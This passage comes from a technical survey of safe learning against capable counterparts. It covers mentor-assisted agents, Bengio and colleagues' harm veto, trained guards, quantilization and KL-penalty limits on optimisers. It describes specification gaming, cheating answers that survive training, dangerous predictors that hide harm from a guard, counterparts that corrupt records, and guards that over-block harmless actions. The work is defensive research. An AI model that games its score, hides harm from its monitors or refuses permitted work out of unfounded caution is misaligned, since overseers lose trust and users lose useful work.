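A simplex of actions is manageable because it has few corners. Choosing a point inside it is never better than picking a corner at random with suitable probabilities, so the learner can run Exp3 on the corners. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2*n* flat sides but 2<sup>*n*</sup> corners, or about 10<sup>15</sup> when *n* is 50.

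The hard case with a simplex of outcomes is especially important because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. A designer who classifies results as "on time", "late" or "sabotaged" is using one. Exp3 still works if there are few actions, but the efficient method for balls no longer applies if the actions vary continuously in many dimensions and the list of outcomes is long.

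Kosoy and Pathak prove hardness for the cube using the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. An action gives each point *i* a number *x*<sub>*i*</sub> between −1 and 1. They construct a hypothesis under which the action's worst-case value increases with the sum of (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)² over all lines. The sum is highest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1 and each line between the groups contributes 4. In a triangle, the action (1, 1, −1) gives 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, which is the highest possible sum because no division separates all three pairs. Finding the best action therefore solves the maximum-cut problem for the graph.

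Planning is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis, so learning is hard too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan. Someone who knows the hypothesis can simulate an adversary that always gives the worst outcome, run the learner against it, and pick one of the learner's actions at random. If the learner's average regret is low, that action is probably close to the best one.

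Kosoy and Pathak require an efficient learner to keep its regret over *T* rounds below *T* raised to a fixed power less than 1. Without this condition, any slow learner could qualify by playing arbitrary actions until enough rounds had passed for its calculation to count as fast relative to *T*. If the calculation takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, the learner would waste an exponential number of rounds, although its average regret would eventually approach zero.

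### Easy planning with hard learning

Kosoy and Pathak give an example in which planning is easy but learning is not. It uses cliques, groups of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. The true hypothesis is a hidden group of *k* points out of *n*. In each round, the learner names a group of *k* points, and the adversary shows it a graph in which the hidden points form a clique. The reward is the fraction of pairs in the named group that are joined.

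If the learner knows the hidden group, planning is easy because naming that group always earns 1. But suppose the adversary shows the same graph every round. Any group that is not a clique then misses at least one pair, so with *k* = 10 the learner loses at least 1/45 per round until it names a clique. A learner with low regret would therefore find a clique of size *k* whenever one exists. That problem is NP-hard, and 50 points already contain about 10 billion groups of ten.

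A learner with limited computing power may keep losing here even though it has all the evidence it needs. With unlimited computing power, it could name a clique in the part of the graph that has appeared in every round so far. Each time this earned less than 1, the learner could rule out at least one pair of points as part of the hidden group. A graph of 50 points has only 1,225 pairs, so the total loss could not exceed 1,225 however long the game lasted.

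NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and many graphs have cliques that are easy to find. An agent facing ordinary uncertainty might never meet a hard case, but an adversary that chooses the hypothesis and the outcomes has a reason to look for one.

Another approach is to restrict what the adversary can do. In smoothed online learning, the adversary must spread its probability over a minimum share of the possible outcomes. If outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1 and the minimum share is 0.1, the adversary can't put all its probability on a range narrower than 0.1. Kosoy and Pathak note that this restriction allows efficient learning if the learner has a fast way to find the best hypothesis for given data. The designer must know the restriction in advance, and the restriction does not hold for a counterpart that can choose one exact outcome.

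## Ruling out irreversible harm

The regret bounds in the previous section assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. A bad action in a robust bandit reduces the reward in that round only, and in tabular reinforcement learning the agent returns to the start after every episode. A trap is a situation in which no later action can recover the lost value. A capable counterpart may be able to set one, for example by persuading the agent to hand over control of a bank account.

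### Why learning needs recoverable mistakes

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. In one environment, *a* earns 1 at every step, but taking *b* even once makes all later rewards 0. Another environment swaps the two actions. An agent that begins with *a* with probability *p* loses about (1 − *p*)*T* in reward over *T* steps if *b* is the fatal action, and about *pT* if *a* is. One of these losses is at least *T*/2, so no agent can have regret that grows more slowly than *T* in both environments.

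An agent that refuses to explore may also miss out on reward. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and an untried one leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 at every step from then on. A maximin agent keeps to the familiar action and may forgo 0.7 per step, while an agent that tries the other action may permanently lose 0.3 per step.

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can return from every state, or that someone resets it periodically. Some researchers instead measure regret only from the agent's current situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that, by that measure, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as successful because all its available actions are equally bad. Kosoy writes that learners designed for such standards usually explore at random,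 so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A low average loss is also the wrong goal when each loss is a chance of catastrophe. If an agent's regret averages 0.01 because it has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, it survives them all with probability 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of surviving each round instead of adding up rewards.

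An agent facing possible traps needs information that it cannot safely collect by experiment. A trusted person can supply it by demonstrating what to do.

### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent with a prior over many models of the world. At each step, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. This is maximin over a finite set that changes as the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A larger β makes the agent more pessimistic.

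Suppose a familiar action earns 0.5 per step under every model. An untried action earns 0.9 per step under two models with weights 0.6 and 0.33, but 0 forever under a third model with weight 0.07. With β = 0.9, the agent leaves out the third model and takes the untried action. With β = 0.95, it has to include the third model, so it stays with the familiar action.

Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. To decide when, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

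Suppose the agent with β = 0.95 is sure that the mentor would take the untried action, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With probability 0.93 the agent draws a model in which the mentor earns 0.4 more, and the margin is below 0.4 with probability 0.2. The agent defers when both happen, which is on about 19% of steps. Once the mentor has taken the action and earned 0.9, Bayes' rule eliminates the pessimistic model, and the agent can take the action itself.

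Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*<sub>*E*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*E*</sub> is the prior weight of a model that matches the true environment until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until *E* happens, this model predicts exactly what the true one does, so no evidence can count against it. While it is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks a better action or, if there is none, defers. The designer does not have to define *E* or even think of it.

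When *w*<sub>*E*</sub> is small, the bound is useful only if β is very close to 1. If *w*<sub>*E*</sub> is 0.001, β = 0.95 gives 1 − 50 = −49, which guarantees nothing, and a guarantee of 0.99 requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period. This raises the weight of the true model and, in the same proportion, the weight of its disaster-predicting copy.

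The theorem also requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, which is the realizability assumption that motivated credal sets. A program must be able to recognise *E* within the time and memory limits that define the model class, and the true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The general algorithm is intractable.

The agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's would from the same point, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to 0, but there is no bound on how long either takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

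But the protection applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad. A very pessimistic agent would leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor, just as it would leave the first disaster.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related approach that uses a pessimistic imitation of a trusted policy to restrain an optimiser.

### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning measures the agent against the best policy for the true environment, not against the person who advises it. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The adviser can otherwise perform poorly. If there are ten actions and none leads to a trap, someone who picks at random qualifies with ε = 0.05.

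Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, let the adviser act, unless the current hypothesis has been discarded and some other action passes the check.
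3. Update the weights on everything observed, including the adviser's choices, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

In the example with actions *a* and *b*, suppose the agent wants to take *a* but has not ruled out that it is fatal. The adviser would never take *a* if it were fatal, so the agent delegates once. The adviser takes *a*, which shows the agent that *a* is not fatal. The agent could not have learned this by experimenting safely, and it can now continue alone.

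As long as the true hypothesis remains, every action that passes the check is one the adviser might really take, so it cannot lead to a trap. However, an unlucky run of observations could make the agent discard the true hypothesis. With *N* hypotheses that start with equal weight, this happens with probability at most roughly *N*η. Lowering the threshold η reduces this risk, but the agent then keeps false hypotheses for longer and delegates more.

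Kosoy's bounds depend on how much the agent values the future. If rewards are discounted by γ per step, the effective horizon is *H* = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Ignoring all other factors, the average regret per step is at most about *H*<sup>−1/4</sup>, and the agent delegates about *H*<sup>1/4</sup> times. A horizon of 10,000 steps therefore gives a regret of at most about 0.1 per step with about 10 delegations, and a horizon of 100 million steps gives at most about 0.01 per step with about 100 delegations.

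The omitted factors are large. The regret bound also grows at least as fast as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, which is 1,000 for *N* = 100 hypotheses. Even if every remaining factor were 1, the horizon would have to be about 10<sup>16</sup> steps to bring the bound below 0.1. The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the truth must again be among the hypotheses.

### Asking for help without a prior

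Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the prior with an assumption about similarity. They assume that if the mentor's choice was right in one situation, copying it in another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, for some constant *L*. With *L* = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, the added risk is at most 0.01. The agent doesn't need to know *L*. It asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before.

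Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone is not enough. In general, an agent must keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or accept near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid it. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. Then both its total extra risk over all rounds, compared with the mentor, and the rate at which it asks for help approach 0.

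That condition excludes some simple policies if an adversary picks the situations. Suppose the mentor shuts a valve whenever the pressure exceeds a limit that the agent does not know. The adversary can force endless errors by repeatedly choosing a pressure in the middle of the range where the limit could still lie. The policy becomes learnable if the adversary must spread its choices over a range of pressures, as in smoothed online learning.

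The agent in the follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Its regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, *T*. But if it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, regret grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Over a million steps, the average regret is about 0.03 for *n* = 1 and 0.53 for *n* = 10, leaving out constants. Unlike Kosoy's agent, which can outperform a mediocre adviser, this agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance.

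### Can a mentor judge a more capable counterpart?

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor watching an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry out anything so complicated. For example, a programmer is unlikely to write a concealed back door by accident, but may well approve a long program that contains one. Demonstrating safe behaviour is therefore easier than judging someone else's proposals, and the theorems only require the mentor to demonstrate it.

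This advantage can disappear when the counterpart is more capable. If the counterpart offers a contract, the mentor demonstrates what to do by signing or refusing it, so demonstrating also requires judging a proposal. If the mentor signs a contract with a ruinous clause that nobody noticed, Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not rule out the harm, because it allows events that the mentor causes. Kosoy's adviser would violate the condition of never entering a trap. The agent may also conclude that similar contracts are safe and sign the next one without asking.

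Similarity can mislead the agent in the same way. A forged payment request may differ from a genuine one by a single character in an address. The two are almost identical by most measures of distance, and a counterpart that knows which measure the agent uses can look for such cases.

The counterpart may also corrupt the source of advice. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that trusts an expert whose reports are sometimes genuine and sometimes chosen to mislead. If the misleading reports are frequent enough to make a false hypothesis fit better than the true one, the learner becomes "confidently wrong" and its regret grows in proportion to time.

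A designer can reduce this dependence by having the mentor refuse any proposal the mentor does not fully understand. Refusal then has to be safe, and the agent gives up any useful proposals from the counterpart that the mentor does not fully understand.

### A veto on plausible harm

A veto lets the agent choose its actions but blocks those that might do serious harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the veto on the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than on the average over all hypotheses.

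Suppose a counterpart offers the agent a software tool. Harm means permanent loss of the agent's data, and the designer wants to block any action whose chance of harm exceeds 0.1. The agent has four hypotheses about the tool.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm | Contribution to the average | Weight needed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is sound | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| It has minor bugs | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
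| It has a serious flaw | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.036 | 0.0495 |
| It is sabotage | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The average chance of harm is 0.0496, so a guard that used the average would let the agent install the tool. The veto ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total down to that row. The last column gives this minimum weight for α = 0.05. The veto keeps the first three hypotheses and drops sabotage. The highest chance of harm among those three is 0.4, so the veto blocks the tool. A simpler rule, which keeps every hypothesis with at least 5% of the top weight, would keep the same three.

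Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the veto never underestimates the chance of harm from any action. This holds because the true hypothesis rarely loses much weight. At each step, the expected next value of the inverse of its weight is no higher than the current value, so the chance that the inverse ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The proof doesn't require independent data, so the result also covers a counterpart that changes its behaviour, provided one of the hypotheses describes how it does so.

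If the weights in the table are the agent's prior, the strength of the guarantee depends on which hypothesis is true. If the tool is sound, δ must exceed 0.05/0.6, so the guarantee holds with probability up to about 0.92. If it has a serious flaw, that probability falls to 0.44. If it is sabotage, nothing is guaranteed, because the veto has dropped the only hypothesis that predicts certain harm. The veto still blocks the tool in this example, but it would allow another action that was dangerous only under the sabotage hypothesis. For the guarantee to hold with probability 0.95 when the tool is sabotage, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

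Bengio and colleagues also give a rule for independent data. It finds the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and chance of harm, and uses that hypothesis's chance of harm as the estimate. Here the serious flaw has the highest product, 0.036, so the estimate is again 0.4. This rule needs no α, but its guarantee holds only after an unknown amount of data, and an adaptive counterpart does not produce independent data.

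The veto also depends on accurate records of harm. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when the records show it. No evidence can separate the two while the records are correct. If the counterpart then corrupts the records, the evidence favours the rival, and the veto may no longer protect against unrecorded harm. With a small α, the veto keeps both hypotheses until the first corruption. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the veto can block actions by the agent that would cause this first corruption, but it cannot block the counterpart's own actions.

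Bengio and colleagues list avoiding the need for a single hypothesis that correctly describes the whole world as an open problem. Hypotheses that describe only part of the world, as credal sets do, are a natural candidate for solving it.

### How over-caution shows itself

A cautious veto may block far too many actions. Bengio and colleagues tested theirs on a bandit with ten actions that explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent therefore favours the actions most likely to kill it. When α was close to 1, the veto rarely intervened and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the veto rejected almost every action, so deaths and rewards were both low. At values in between, the veto performed much like a guard that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths.

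Even a guard that knew the true chances of harm allowed many deaths when the experimenters set the limit on each action's risk at 0.1. An agent that accepts a 0.1 risk of death 25 times dies with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 0.93. Keeping the total risk below 0.1 would require a limit of about 0.004 per action. With that limit, the veto would block the tool even if minor bugs were the worst plausible hypothesis.

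Over-caution can also sustain itself. Because the agent never installs the tool, it never sees the tool work, and the hypothesis that the tool has a serious flaw may keep its weight indefinitely. A counterpart that wanted to stop the agent from doing something useful would only have to make harm look plausible. Signs of this problem are that the veto blocks very different kinds of actions because of the same hypothesis, and that no evidence the agent can collect would change the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, but this again raises the question of what a mentor can judge.

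*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guards that decide whether to run a program, where the danger lies in what the program computes. It proves that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and no others. A guard that blocks every dangerous program must therefore block some harmless ones too, though the theorem does not show how many. Caution can also hurt performance considerably in practice. In a trap-bandit experiment, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* found that its cautious agent had substantially higher regret when the setting was relatively safe.

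### Guards built from trained predictors

Exact Bayesian weights are impractical to compute for a realistic range of hypotheses, so recent proposals train a predictor to estimate the chance of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Used as a guard, it can block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety instructions. For example, if "do not disrupt the service" could mean avoiding either shutdowns or delays, the guard would block an action likely to cause only delays.

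*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that compares the risk of answering a query with the risk of withholding the answer. The guard withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm.) If the chance of harm is 0.01 without the answer and 0.05 with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.65. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.55, they rise by only about 0.2. A fixed limit of 0.1 on the chance of harm would allow the answer in the first case and block it in the second, although withholding it in the second case would lower the chance of harm only from 0.55 to 0.5.

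Training could by chance produce a dangerous predictor that hid harm from the guard. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

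They argue that *R* is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. These arguments suggest that small values are plausible, but a designer would need evidence about both numbers in an actual system.

The guarantee does not cover honest errors from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or queries that an adversary has designed to mislead the predictor. It also measures harm by its expected value under the predictor's ideal Bayesian target, which averages over hypotheses, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data do not reveal. For the software tool, that average would put the chance of harm at 0.0496, whereas the veto used 0.4.

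A counterpart may also react when a guard blocks its proposals. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives the exact trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing harmful ones when the guard does not affect later proposals. In that case, a limited sample is enough to certify a guard, although a guard that blocks everything may also be certified. If blocking does change later proposals, error rates measured beforehand may no longer predict how the guard will perform. If a guard misses 5% of harmful proposals and the counterpart can submit ten independent variations, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.40, and a counterpart that learns from each refusal could raise that probability.

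## Limiting a more capable optimiser

A guard can only block harm it recognises, but a designer may have to rely on a system that finds plans nobody can fully check. The system's goal may also be slightly wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists examples of such errors being exploited by weak systems. A program playing a boat-racing game drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and simulated walkers gained speed by growing large legs and falling over. Here the optimiser itself is the counterpart. Better search can make the problem worse, because the highest-scoring plans may be the ones that exploit an error in the score.

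Let *U* be the score the system maximises and *c* a cost that the score leaves out. The designer doesn't know *c*, but may know that ordinary behaviour rarely incurs it. The methods in this section therefore start from a base policy the designer already trusts, which is a probability distribution over actions or plans, such as those a competent person would choose.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers, summarised before publication in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), proposes a compromise between imitating the base policy and maximising the score. A *q*-quantilizer ranks actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of the base policy's distribution. At *q* = 1 it copies the base policy, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the base policy could take.

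| Plan | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost | Probability at *q* = 0.1 | Probability at *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clever | 0.099 | 9 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Exploits an error | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A maximiser would always choose the last plan. The quantilizer limits its probability, because restricting the draw to the top fraction *q* multiplies each action's base probability γ(*a*) by at most 1/*q*. For every cost function that is never negative,

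Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. In the table, the base policy has an expected cost of 0.001, so the bound at *q* = 0.01 is 0.1, which the quantilizer reaches exactly.

A similar bound holds even if a hostile system makes the choice. Suppose the designer draws 100 plans from the base policy and lets the system pick one. The chosen plan can't do more harm than all 100 would together, so its expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single plan drawn from the base policy. This requires that the system cannot influence the draw and that the plans do harm only if someone carries them out.

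### What is left after a hundred choices

Suppose the quantilizer makes 100 independent choices, each with an expected cost of up to 0.1. If costs add up, its total expected cost could reach 10, compared with 0.1 for the base policy. If a cost of 1 means a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.095, under the base policy, and could be as high as 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.99997, under the quantilizer. To keep the total expected cost at 0.1, the designer would have to set *q* = 1 and give up optimisation.

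The result can be worse if the harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose the base policy makes 100 choices, each between two harmless options that it picks with equal probability, and only one sequence of choices does damage, perhaps because it spells out a malicious program. The base policy produces that sequence with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 applied to each choice can always take the higher-scoring option. This only doubles the option's probability at each choice, but over 100 choices it can raise the probability of the harmful sequence to 1.

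The designer can instead quantilize once over complete plans for all 100 choices. The factor is then 1/*q* for any cost, including costs that depend on combinations of choices. With *q* = 0.01, the bound for additive costs is still 10, but the designer has to trust the base policy's distribution over whole plans.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds that simply sampling among high-reward policies typically gives no good guarantee when some states report false rewards. Its alternative favours policies that collect reward in many different states, because those rewards are very unlikely to all be false, whereas a policy that stays in one state may have found a false reward.

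### The worst case that quantilization solves

Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden cost averages at most *k* under the base policy. For any other distribution *S* over actions, let *r* be the largest ratio *S*(*a*)/γ(*a*). An adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action with that ratio, so

worst-case value of *S* = expected score − *kr*.

Choosing an action with certainty when its base probability is one in a million gives *r* = 1,000,000, and an action that the base policy never takes could do unlimited harm. If *r* is capped, the best distribution gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which makes it a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*r*. Quantilization is therefore maximin over a set of possible utility functions, and the best *q* depends on *k*.

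For example, suppose scores under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *k* = 0.001. The average score in the top fraction *q* is 1 − *q*/2, so the guarantee is 1 − *q*/2 − 0.001/*q*.

| *q* | Expected score | Bound on hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
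| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1.000 | −0.0005 |

The guarantee is highest at *q* = √(2*k*), or about 0.045. Mild optimisation captures most of the available score here, and optimising harder adds more possible harm than score. If *k* were 0.5 or more, the best choice would be to imitate the base policy.

Everything above assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, the average loss can be small even when some actions lose a lot. Suppose the actions in the top half by score each lose 1,000 and those in the bottom half each gain 1,000. The base policy averages 0, but a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 loses 1,000. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but never worse than some fixed loss, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee. In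 the companion post *When to Use Quantilization*, Carey considers unlimited effects in both directions the realistic model for a fully general autonomous task. It was still an open question whether some useful narrower tasks meet Taylor's assumption.

Carey also tested quantilizers that imitated the best of several hundred or several thousand human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In all three, they achieved more of the intended reward than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The learners only approximated the distributions in the theorem, so these results measure the method's usefulness more than they test its bound.

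### Penalising divergence from the base policy

A more common approach, especially for training language models, subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/γ(*a*)),

which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to γ(*a*)e<sup>*U*(*a*)/λ</sup>, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives.

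For the four plans in the first table, λ = 20 gives the exploit a probability of about 0.10, the same as quantilizing with *q* = 0.01. But the clever plan also gets only about 0.10, whereas the quantilizer gives it 0.9. Halving λ to 10 raises the exploit's probability to 0.92. The penalty depends on how large the scores are, and errors can produce the largest scores.

A limit on divergence also gives weaker protection against rare actions than a quantilizer does. Without ties at the cut-off, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy. The next table shows how probable other policies could make an action of base probability one in a million while staying within the quantilizer's distance from the base policy under each measure. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π(*a*)/γ(*a*) − 1)² under the base policy.

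| Limit | Highest probability of the rare action |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times its base probability | 0.0001 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 0.38 |
| Total variation of 0.99 | 0.99 |

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how rare large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true utility. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy. Suppose an action with base probability 10<sup>−12</sup> is mistakenly given a reward of a million. Taking it with probability 0.001 raises the average reward by 1,000 but adds only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. The reward models that Kwa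 and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that if cheating and honest answers get the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the base policy's ratio of cheating answers to accepted answers on each prompt. If 2% of the base policy's accepted answers to a prompt are cheating answers, 2% still are after training, although accepted answers may have become much more common.

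### When the base policy is an imitation

A designer rarely has the trusted person's exact policy, so they usually train a model to predict what that person would do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent's divergence from such a model small guarantees little about its divergence from the person.

Suppose the person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it probability 0.00001 because it has too little data to rule the action out. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time diverges from the imitator by only 0.06 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Training makes the imitator give high probability to what the person does, but not zero probability to everything the person would refuse to do.

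Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any model of the person, and any event that has not yet happened.
2. Make a copy of the model that behaves identically until the event happens, then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The copy needs only a little extra code, to recognise the event and search for high-reward actions. If the extra code is *n* bits long, the copy's weight is at least about 2<sup>−*n*</sup> times the original's.
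4. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no evidence has changed that ratio.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can act as the copy would, at a total cost of about *n* bits of divergence for the rest of its life.

If *n* is 200 and the agent takes a million more actions, the average is 0.0002 bits per action, however extreme its behaviour. A similar copy made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoid unprecedented disasters in the previous section, but here the copy lets the optimiser behave as the person never would.

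More training data helps very little. Some simple events occur during training, but the complexity of the simplest future event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so new situations that take little code to describe keep appearing.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral served as the base policy and also played the student. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, because after those the base model also gave a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats,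 the agent learned to do this only some of the time.

A budget of 10 nats would allow a pattern that occurs in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model, comparing transcripts, picked the base policy over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's within a small KL budget. However, it used only a few training runs and did not test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general.

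### Imitating only what the person might do

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It uses the same weight rule as Bengio and colleagues' veto to select all plausible models of the person, then gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
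| Ask for details | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Say nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks the person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the cautious policy never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any other policy therefore diverges from the cautious policy at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. The cautious policy gives zero probability to an action the person would never take, so no finite limit on divergence allows that action.

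In exchange, the agent has to ask for help, and may do so constantly at first. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite over all time, so the probability of asking falls towards zero. The theorem again assumes realizability, here meaning that the person's true policy is among the models. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently for a realistic class of models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a small collection of trained models where a catastrophe is possible.

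*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to rewards instead, by having the agent consider a large negative reward possible. After seeing consistently high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes.

### Penalties on where a policy leads

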